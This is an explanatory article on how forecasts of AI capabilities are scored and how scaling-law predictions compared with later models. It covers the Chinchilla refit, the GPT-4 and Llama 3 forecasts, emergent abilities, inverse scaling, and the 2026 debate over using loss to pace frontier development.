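# How well past forecasts of AI capabilities held up against later models

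## What a capability forecast is and how it is scored

A capability forecast is a prediction of what artificial intelligence (AI) models will be able to do by a later date. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software or operate a computer. Since 2018, researchers, survey panels, paid forecasters and scenario writers have published many forecasts. Enough of the target dates have passed to compare the predictions with what later models did.

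A reader can check a forecast only if it has a quantity, a date and a resolution, meaning the outcome that settles the question and the rule for judging it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a dated story of how AI might develop, called claims about the future "often frustratingly vague" and gave numbers for its own, including a score of 85% by mid-2025 on a programming test, SWE-bench Verified. The best score at that point was 74.5%, so the forecast missed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) quotes his own March 2025 article, which said that the next leap after 2026 "might take us into beyond-human-level problem solving". That remark can't be scored, because it names no test and "might" is consistent with any outcome.

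Forecasters arrive at their numbers in several ways:

- Fits: researchers measure small models, fit a formula to the results and read off the value for a larger one. Such a formula is a scaling law if it relates a model's error to its size, training data or computing power. Other fits draw on published results from many developers' models.
- Trend lines: the forecaster plots a quantity against the calendar and extends the line.
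- Surveys: organisers ask many experts for dates or probabilities.
- Tournaments: organisers rank or pay people for accuracy. Some recruit superforecasters, people with a proven record in earlier tournaments, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 did.
- Scenarios: writers tell one possible future in dated steps, sometimes with a timeline model behind it that combines several trends.

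Scenarios need to be graded with some care because a story follows a single path. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level general AI and that their median dates were somewhat later. For example, someone who gives 25% to 2027 and 15% to each of the next five years has 2027 as the most likely year and 2029 as the median. A grader who treats the story's dates as medians will conclude that its writers' forecasts were too early, even if their probabilities were right.

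### The tests that forecasters ask about

Many forecasts concern benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score models. Eight tests recur:

- MATH: 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions.
- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects.
- The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO): a yearly contest for secondary-school students, with six problems that call for full proofs.
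- SWE-bench Verified: 500 real software problems in the Python language, which human annotators checked for errors.
- FrontierMath: several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.
- Cybench: tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a program.
- OSWorld: 361 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.
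- RE-Bench: seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 that of a human expert's solution.

### Scoring probabilities

The simplest way to grade forecasts is to count hits. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by an investor, has graded 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. Counting hits treats a failed forecast made with 55% confidence the same as one made with certainty. Distinguishing between them requires each forecast to include a probability.

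The usual score for yes-or-no questions comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was looking for a rule that would not tempt forecasters to write down something other than what they believed. In its present form, for n questions:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80%, 60% and 10% to three events and only the first happens. The squared gaps are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, and their average is 0.14. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who picks probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) compares the survey experts' score of 0.19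 with this random baseline. Brier's original formula also added the squared gap for the opposite outcome, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.

Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% instead worsens the expected score to 0.30, and reporting 50% worsens it to 0.25. Statisticians call a rule proper if misreporting never improves the expected score, and strictly proper if misreporting always worsens it. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the general theory and shows that some appealing rules are not proper, including the one that scores a forecast by the probability density it placed on the true value.

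The logarithmic score is the other strictly proper rule in common use:

Logarithmic score = ln(probability given to what happened)

A higher logarithmic score is better, and 0 is perfect. Gneiting and Raftery write all scores so that higher is better, but most recent statistical work reverses the sign, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), so readers have to check which convention a published table uses. The Brier and logarithmic rules differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 10% chance and another gave it 1%, their Brier scores are close, at 0.81 and 0.98, but their logarithmic scores are −2.3 and −4.6. A forecaster who gave it 0% gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset.

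For a quantity, such as a benchmark score, the same formula applies to the probability density at the true value. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, uses this rule to score them. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making foundation, analysed AI questions it had commissioned on Metaculus and assigned a score of zero to a flat forecast, which spreads probability evenly over the permitted range. On a scale from 0 to 100, the flat density is 0.01 per point. A forecaster who gives the true value a density of 0.04, four times the flat density, scores ln 4, or about 1.4.

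### Scoring ranges and speed

Many forecasters give a range instead of a full distribution, for instance one that they think has an 80% chance of holding the true value. The check is to count:

Interval coverage = outcomes inside their stated ranges / all outcomes

If five of ten 80% ranges contain the outcome, coverage is 50% and the ranges were too narrow. But a forecaster can easily game coverage, reaching 80% with eight ranges wide enough to be sure of containing the outcome and two that are sure to miss it. Gneiting and Raftery therefore describe good forecasting as making forecasts as sharp (concentrated) as possible while keeping them calibrated, so that stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Their interval score combines sharpness and calibration in one number. In the version where lower is better, an 80% range scores its width plus ten times the distance by which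 the outcome falls outside it. If the outcome is 70, a range of 40 to 60 scores 20 + 100 = 120, while a range of 30 to 75 scores its width, 45.

None of these scores gives the size of an error in terms of speed. The pace ratio does:

Pace ratio = (actual value − starting value) / (forecast value − starting value)

Suppose the score on a benchmark is 40%, the forecast for next year is 80%, and the actual score turns out to be 60%. The ratio of the actual gain to the forecast gain is 20/40 = 0.5, so progress was half as fast as forecast. A ratio above 1 means that progress was faster than forecast.

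The score depends a good deal on the scale, and a logarithmic scale is the natural choice for quantities that grow by multiplication. One example is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If the time horizon starts at 1 hour, the forecast is 16 hours and the result is 4 hours, then dividing the actual increase by the forecast increase gives 3/15, or 0.2. Measuring both increases in doublings gives 2/4, or 0.5.

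An average of several ratios also depends on how they are weighted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and put overall progress at 58% to 66% of the forecast pace if each category of prediction counts equally. If each prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%, because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. The group prefers the lower figures because it considers computing power less central than what models can do, which is a reasonable argument but still a judgement.

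The starting value can also change. The group later lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI software research in early 2025, so its figure for the end of that year was close to its original figure for the beginning. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the group put the overall pace at 70% to 90%, after dropping some of the 2025 predictions from the evaluation. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had used an outside estimate to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that the amount AI was speeding up AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Because the estimates and the set of predictions change, a pace ratio needs to be reported with its date and inputs.

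### Bias and overconfidence

Bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as expecting progress later than it comes. Overconfidence is a failure of calibration in which outcomes fall outside the stated ranges too often. A forecaster can have either without the other, though people tend to confuse them.

In a hypothetical example, the best scores on ten benchmarks a year from now turn out to be 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 65, 66, 67, 75 and 80. Anna and Ben each made a single forecast and used it for all ten.

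| | Central forecast | 80% range | Average error | Ranges that held | Average interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50 | 30 to 70 | 15 too low | 8 of 10 | 55 |
| Ben | 65 | 62 to 68 | 0 | 4 of 10 | 39 |

Anna's best guesses were too low every time, but her ranges contained the result as often as she said they would. Ben's had no bias, but he was badly overconfident, and his ranges missed far more often than he said they would. The interval score still favours Ben because it penalises wide ranges as well as misses. His misses were mostly small, while Anna's ranges were forty points wide on every question. Ben's forecasts are more useful to someone who wants a best guess, but Anna's ranges are a safer guide to how bad things could get.

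Coverage is a coarse test of calibration. Open Philanthropy used a finer one, checking the percentile of each forecast distribution at which the true value fell. For a well-calibrated forecaster, these percentiles spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Anna's all lie in the upper half, so this test would have shown that she was miscalibrated. Open Philanthropy found an even spread for its Metaculus questions taken together. When it sorted them by subject, it found that forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, errors that had cancelled out in the combined results.

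For yes-or-no questions, Open Philanthropy measured overconfidence by fitting a curve that relates outcomes to the logarithm of the forecasters' stated odds. If events given 90% happen 75% of the time, and events given 10% happen 25% of the time, the forecasters stated odds of 9 to 1 when the right odds were 3 to 1. The logarithm of 9 is twice that of 3, so the measure is 2. Any value above 1 indicates overconfidence.

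### Baselines

A score means little until something sets the standard. Brier's example was ten forecasts of rain in a spell when it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale, and a person with no skill who said 30% every day would have scored 0.42. Meteorologists turn the comparison into a skill score:

Skill score = (forecaster's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

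A skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who does no better than the baseline, and negative for one who does worse. Brier's forecaster gets 0.55. Gneiting and Raftery stress that raw scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions. A Brier score of 0.15 on easy questions may reflect less ability than 0.22 on hard ones. Skill scores also help with this problem.

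AI forecasters lack the long historical record that weather forecasters have, so they use two simple baselines instead, "no change" and "the trend continues". Suppose a benchmark score was 25% a year ago and is 40% today. "No change" gives 40% for next year, and a straight line gives 55%. If the forecast is 50% and the result is 60%, the forecaster is off by 10 points, "no change" by 20 and the trend by 5. The forecaster beat "no change", which is a low bar in a field that moves this fast, but did worse than the trend.

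The trend is a fairer baseline, but the forecaster has to choose which trend to use. Growth by a constant factor would have given 64% in the same example. Both straight-line and constant-factor growth eventually pass 100%, so forecasts near that ceiling need a curve that flattens. The result also depends on which period the trend is fitted to. Todd gave figures for the end of 2026 as a "continuation of trend", and several underestimated progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also says he had not fully appreciated that on a logarithmic curve a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

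### What makes scoring hard

The most basic problem is that few questions have resolved. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions in 2019, and by June 2023 only 69 had a clear answer. Levermore had 32 milestones, but only seven informed the 50% point of his calibration curve and only one informed the 90% point. Chance can easily distort results from samples this small. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten 80% ranges, six or fewer will contain the true value about one time in eight. Long-range questions also resolve last, so early scorecards overrepresent short-range ones.

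That one-in-eight figure assumes that outcomes are independent, which they seldom are in AI. A single strong new model can raise scores on programming, mathematics and computer use in the same week. In 2025 AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts on five benchmarks from 421 people. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes scores on these benchmarks as quite correlated, perhaps because they all depend on one general ability. Five near-misses in the same direction may therefore provide little more evidence than one. Adding respondents does not help either, because their forecasts for a benchmark are all scored against the same result. Epoch AI reports that 86.6% of 149 stated ranges for RE-Bench contained the actual score, but this tested the forecasts against only one outcome.

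Even carefully written resolution rules can cause problems. The 2016 survey asked when tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do them within a year if it chose to. Levermore could only look for public achievements, so he thinks his count is probably too low. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risk categories in April 2025, which left one of AI Digest's questions without an answer. The maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks that July, so scores from before and after are not fully comparable. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses a January prediction by its author that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She decided in the summer that she had been wrong, then looked closer and found the matter more ambiguous than she had assumed.

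The choice of questions can also bias the record. Researchers build new benchmarks out of tasks that current models fail, and forecast organisers prefer tests where scores still have room to rise. Scores that start near zero can hardly fall, and some of the early failures may have shallow causes that the next model removes. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% when the benchmark appeared in late 2024, and within a month OpenAI's o3 model had raised it to about 25%. Forecasters who underestimate progress on tests like this have made a real error, but they may not make the same error about abilities that weren't chosen for looking hard.

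A model's score depends on the tools a tester supplies, the number of attempts and how much computing power the tester allows while the model works. If a model solves a problem on 30% of independent attempts and a computer can recognise a right answer, ten attempts will solve it 97% of the time. Forecasts of 30% and 97% could then both be correct for the same model. Scores also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3, whereas Epoch AI's own tests of o3 gave at most 18.7%, and Epoch AI's tests settled the FrontierMath question at the end of 2025. For RE-Bench, the final value came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Testers had not run two other leading models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which might have scored higher, so a forecast that looks accurate against that value may have been too low.

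## Predicting a large model from smaller ones

The largest models cost so much to train that a laboratory can usually train each of them only once. Its engineers therefore use curves fitted to the results of small models to choose the large model's design and forecast its performance. They have more control than most other forecasters of AI, since the laboratory chooses the model, the data and the training method. But their forecast is for a given amount of computing power, and doesn't predict when anyone will have that much.

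### Fitting the curve

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure of success with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, 25% gives 1.39, and 100% gives 0. The average over many tokens is the model's loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and a lower loss is better.

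To forecast the loss of a large model, a laboratory takes these steps:

1. Fix the training method and the mixture of data.
2. Train small models on several budgets of computing power, varying their size and the amount of text.
3. Measure each model's loss on text it has not seen, and keep the lowest loss at each budget.
4. Fit a formula to those lowest losses.
5. Put the large model's budget into the formula, and record the answer before the large run ends.

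The formula is often a power law with a floor:

Loss = c + a × C^(−b)

Here C is the computing power, and a and b determine how quickly the loss falls. The constant c is the loss that remains however much computing power is used, because text is partly unpredictable.

Suppose small runs with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computing power reach losses of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5. The first hundredfold increase cut the loss by 1.0 and the second by 0.5, so a third should cut it by 0.25, to 1.25. If this pattern continued, the loss would approach a floor of 1.0. A power law with no floor, drawn through the last two points, would instead forecast 1.13. If the measured loss of the largest run had been 1.52 instead of 1.50, the first method would have forecast 1.29, so an error of 0.02 would have changed the forecast by 0.04.

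The forecast therefore depends on the formula continuing to fit well beyond the data used to derive it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because different experimental conditions can give different slopes. The best-known example concerns how large a model should be.

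### How large should the model be?

This part of the record is history, but it set the pattern for later work. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They found that loss followed simple power laws. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data:

Loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

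Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by 5%, because it multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. A similar law with an exponent of about 0.05 relates loss to computing power, so ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by about 11%.

A laboratory with more computing power can train a larger model or train on more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27, where C is computing power. They advised laboratories to train very large models and to stop well before the loss levelled off. Most developers followed roughly this pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

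Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best balance in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of text, they varied the size of the model at nine fixed budgets of computing power, and they fitted one formula to all the final losses:

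Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor on the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by limited training text. Training takes about C = 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so for a fixed C, a larger N means a smaller D. Loss is lowest when the two terms are balanced, and the best N then grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β).

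The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. The difference from 0.73 looks small but grows quickly with the distance of the forecast. For 100 times the computing power:

| | Growth in parameters | Growth in training text |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 0.73 | 100^0.73 ≈ 29 times | 100^0.27 ≈ 3.5 times |
| Exponent of 0.50 | 100^0.50 = 10 times | 100^0.50 = 10 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. Engineers usually lower it gradually over a run, and the earlier experiments used the same schedule for every model. A model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so using mid-run losses makes short training look worse than it is. This contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Many of the earlier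 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the relationship curves slightly at larger sizes.

The researchers' fits gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for the computing power used to train Gopher. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. On 62 tasks from another benchmark, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1%, against 54.4% for Gopher.

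The result settled the practical question, since a much smaller model had performed better with the same compute. But it compared only two large models, with no tests at sizes in between, so it could not establish the exact exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that the curvature in their data might mean they were still overestimating the best model size.

### Chinchilla's stated uncertainty

The exponent in the formula fitted to all the losses had an 80% range of only 0.454 to 0.455, which excluded the central estimates from both other methods. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the training runs from a published graph by reading the position and colour of each point, then refitted the same formula.

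Their range was about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times wider than the original. They calculated that a range as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. One of the original researchers confirmed that the published range was too narrow because the fitting program had stopped too early. The program averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them, and the smaller value caused it to stop. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data to estimate the uncertainty, the program again stopped early, so the values barely moved from their starting points.

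The early stop had also distorted the formula. At Chinchilla's scale, the published version implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although the team had used 20 for Chinchilla. The new fit gave an exponent of 0.51 and a ratio of about 20, which agreed with the other two methods and with Chinchilla. The paper's main advice was therefore right, but its stated uncertainty was far too small.

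The corrected formula also helps to explain why Chinchilla won. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained:

Loss = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Putting in the two models gives the following:

| | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Calculated loss | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 67.6% |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its calculated loss slightly compared with Gopher's, but its extra training text lowers it by more. The net difference is only about 0.03, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. A forecaster can therefore predict loss almost exactly and still know little about test scores.

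Kaplan and colleagues also roughly forecast where their own laws would fail. Beyond about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing power, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way, the law for computing power gives a lower loss than the law for data allows. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.) They conjectured that models of this type might reach their best possible performance around there. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model in 2024 with about 440,000 petaflop/s-days, over four times the top of that range, and models have kept improving since. The conjectured ceiling was too low, partly because Kaplan and colleagues assumed that training data would grow slowly.

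### Forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecasts of this kind for a commercial model. The company trained smaller models by the same methods, each with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and measured their losses on internal code excluded from the training data. It then fitted a power law with a floor to those losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used this curve to forecast the model's final loss, and the actual loss was very close to the forecast.

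OpenAI also forecast a result that people care about more directly, the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law:

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Suppose a small model solves a problem on 14% of attempts, so the negative logarithm of its pass rate is 2. If this logarithm halves with every tenfold increase in computing power, it will fall to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, which correspond to pass rates of 37%, 61% and 78%. The pass rate follows an S-shaped curve, but the forecaster only has to extend a simple trend in the logarithm.

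OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its forecasts before training ended. The report shows the forecast for the third-easiest group, which was very accurate. It describes the forecasts for the other groups as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

This was an impressive result over a thousandfold increase in computing power, but it excluded the hardest problems, which matters because new abilities tend to appear on them. If small models solve a problem once in 10,000 attempts, researchers need tens of thousands of attempts to measure the rate, and they have almost nothing to extrapolate from. OpenAI also published no uncertainty ranges around its curves, so no one can score its calibration.

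The report included a task on which extending the trend from smaller models would have given the wrong prediction. In "hindsight neglect", the model reads about a bet and has to judge whether taking it was a good decision. The worked examples in the prompt always pair good bets with wins and bad bets with losses, but in the final question someone wins a bad bet or loses a good one. Scores had fallen as models got larger, because larger models more often judged the decision by its outcome, but GPT-4 scored about 100%.

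*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues, 2024) describes a different method, which Meta used to forecast Llama 3's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Meta's researchers first used small models to relate computing power to the loss on the correct answers. They then related that loss to accuracy, using both the small models and the older, larger Llama 2 models. Combining the two relationships gave a forecast for the largest Llama 3 model that was only slightly too low.

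The older models were needed because the small ones covered too little of the curve relating loss to accuracy. If most small models score close to chance, their results give little evidence of how accuracy rises once the loss gets low. Using the older models means assuming that old and new models with the same loss have the same accuracy, which is less safe if training methods change. Fits across many developers' models depend much more heavily on this kind of assumption.

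Meta also used its small runs to choose the model's size. Extrapolating from them gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The optimal amount of data grew with training compute, C, as C^0.53, close to the C^0.50 that Hoffmann and colleagues found. But the predicted optimum had about 41 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's 20. The rule that model size and data should grow together carried over to a new model family better than the specific ratio did.

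### Sudden abilities

In 2022, researchers began to dispute whether small models can be used to forecast larger models' test scores at all. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples. On MMLU, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer scored close to random guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better, a rise that extending the small models' flat trend would have missed completely.

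Kaplan and colleagues had warned two years earlier that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time gets the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token, this rises to 11%, and at 95% it reaches 60%. Steady improvement per token can therefore look like a sudden jump when only whole answers are scored.

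The researchers tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they gave partial credit for answers that were close, the jumps in scores became smooth curves. With larger test sets, they also found small success rates where earlier graphs had shown zero. In BIG-bench, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only when the right option ranked highest.

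Their argument explains well why the graphs look sudden. It also gives forecasters a useful task, measuring partial success in small models. But the jump in fully correct answers is real for anyone who needs them, since a program with one wrong line may not run. Forecasters also have to know in advance which partial measure will work and how it relates to the final score, and most published examples were smoothed after the results were in.

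Multiple-choice tests complicate prediction further because the loss depends on the probability of the correct text, whereas the score depends on whether the correct option is more probable than the wrong ones. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30% and that of a tempting wrong answer from 10% to 35%, the loss on the right answer improves but the model now gets the question wrong. Chinchilla was better than Gopher overall but did worse on college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios.

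### Trends that reversed

*Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The organisers received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11 tasks, including hindsight neglect. Many of the tasks contained a misleading shortcut, such as repeating a famous phrase when instructed to change it.

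Wei, Kim and colleagues tested larger models on the same 11 tasks in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022). The largest, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, was trained with about five times as much computing power as the largest model in the competition. Scores still fell with size on only four of the tasks. On six others, they fell at first and then rose. The researchers suggested that medium-sized models can detect the distracting task, but only larger ones can ignore it.

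This is worse for a forecaster than a sudden jump, because extending a falling line gets the direction wrong, while extending a flat line only underestimates progress. Five times the computing power is also a small increase in a field where laboratories routinely extrapolate a thousandfold. But the prize's organisers chose the tasks because they ran against the usual trend, so we can infer little about ordinary benchmarks from the proportion of reversals among them.

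### How often task forecasts work

Published successes are not a fair sample either, because a laboratory can publish the forecasts that worked and leave out the rest. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on 46 tasks and found that on 39% of them, performance improved predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, declined, rose and then fell, showed no trend, or were too noisy to use.

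They also found that seemingly harmless details could change the outcome. For example, measuring the loss on different text could reverse which of two training datasets looked better for a task. A formula that worked in one laboratory's experiments may therefore fail in another's, even for the same test.

The 39% measures how often a simple trend appeared, not how often forecasts recorded in advance succeeded, and many of the models were small, which makes noise a bigger problem. Careful selection can make accurate forecasts more likely. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues used about 1% of the target models' computing power to train small models, then forecast the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts were within 2 points for both models. On four others, the average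 error was 6.9 points, and the scores on those tasks were often noisier to begin with.

The evidence supports using small models to forecast a score when the small models already do better than chance, the score is stable from one measurement to the next, and the training method stays the same. It gives much less support for forecasting an ability that none of the small models has.

### Reinforcement learning

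By 2025, laboratories were spending more of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The older scaling laws cover only pretraining.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for a comparable law in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 hours of work by graphics processors (GPUs). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solved:

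Pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the largest test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and forecast the results up to 100,000. The actual results followed the forecast closely. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and forecast up to 45,000.

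This shows that reinforcement learning can be orderly enough to forecast. However, the forecasts extended only to two to three times the computing power, and they covered the later part of a run that had already started. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the halfway point at 10,000 hours, with B equal to 1. It will be at 53% after 50,000 hours and 56% after 100,000, so a forecaster who expected no change after 50,000 hours would be wrong by only three points. The pass rates were also measured on problems similar to those used in training, so it is unclear how well such curves predict performance on other kinds of work.

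### Does predicting text measure capability?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use loss as a common measure of progress, and he published figures for the company's own models. He proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

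The longest public series of losses from a leading laboratory covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the testing organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A forecast that extended the earlier line would have predicted far too little progress.

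In that case a trend over time failed, but the scaling laws may have held throughout. OpenAI may have used much more computing power, better training methods or more code in its training data. Its graph plots the models by date, and Raschka would like to see them plotted against training computing power instead. Without that plot, outsiders cannot tell whether a fit to OpenAI's small models would have predicted the acceleration.

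The measurement may also explain part of the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits the sample is small. It is also unclear whether the series corrects for a change in how the models divide text into tokens.

A more basic objection is that loss barely changed while models improved enormously. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI accepts that this kind of reasoning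 does not reduce a model's loss.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He objected to using loss as a limit because it does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds, a developer could make it look worse without weakening the model, and a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

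OpenAI's older models illustrate the first of these objections. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. In *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a forecast based on loss alone would have ranked those two models in the wrong order.

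These pairs come from the years when reasoning models first appeared, so they may exaggerate the usual size of the effect. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated it more systematically in November 2026. He took 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one. He then fitted a formula that uses this loss and the reasoning model's release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

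At the same loss, models gained 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%) would have happened without any improvement in loss. If the remaining 6.4 points a year came from lower loss, a forecaster who predicted every loss perfectly but assumed a fixed link between loss and capability would have expected only that part of the gain, and the pace ratio would have been about 2.

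Ivanov got similar results whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, so there is less reason to suspect that a series based on code is misleading, at least for open models. He is unsure whether the 52% applies to the leading closed models. A limit on loss would also give developers a reason to work harder on everything else.

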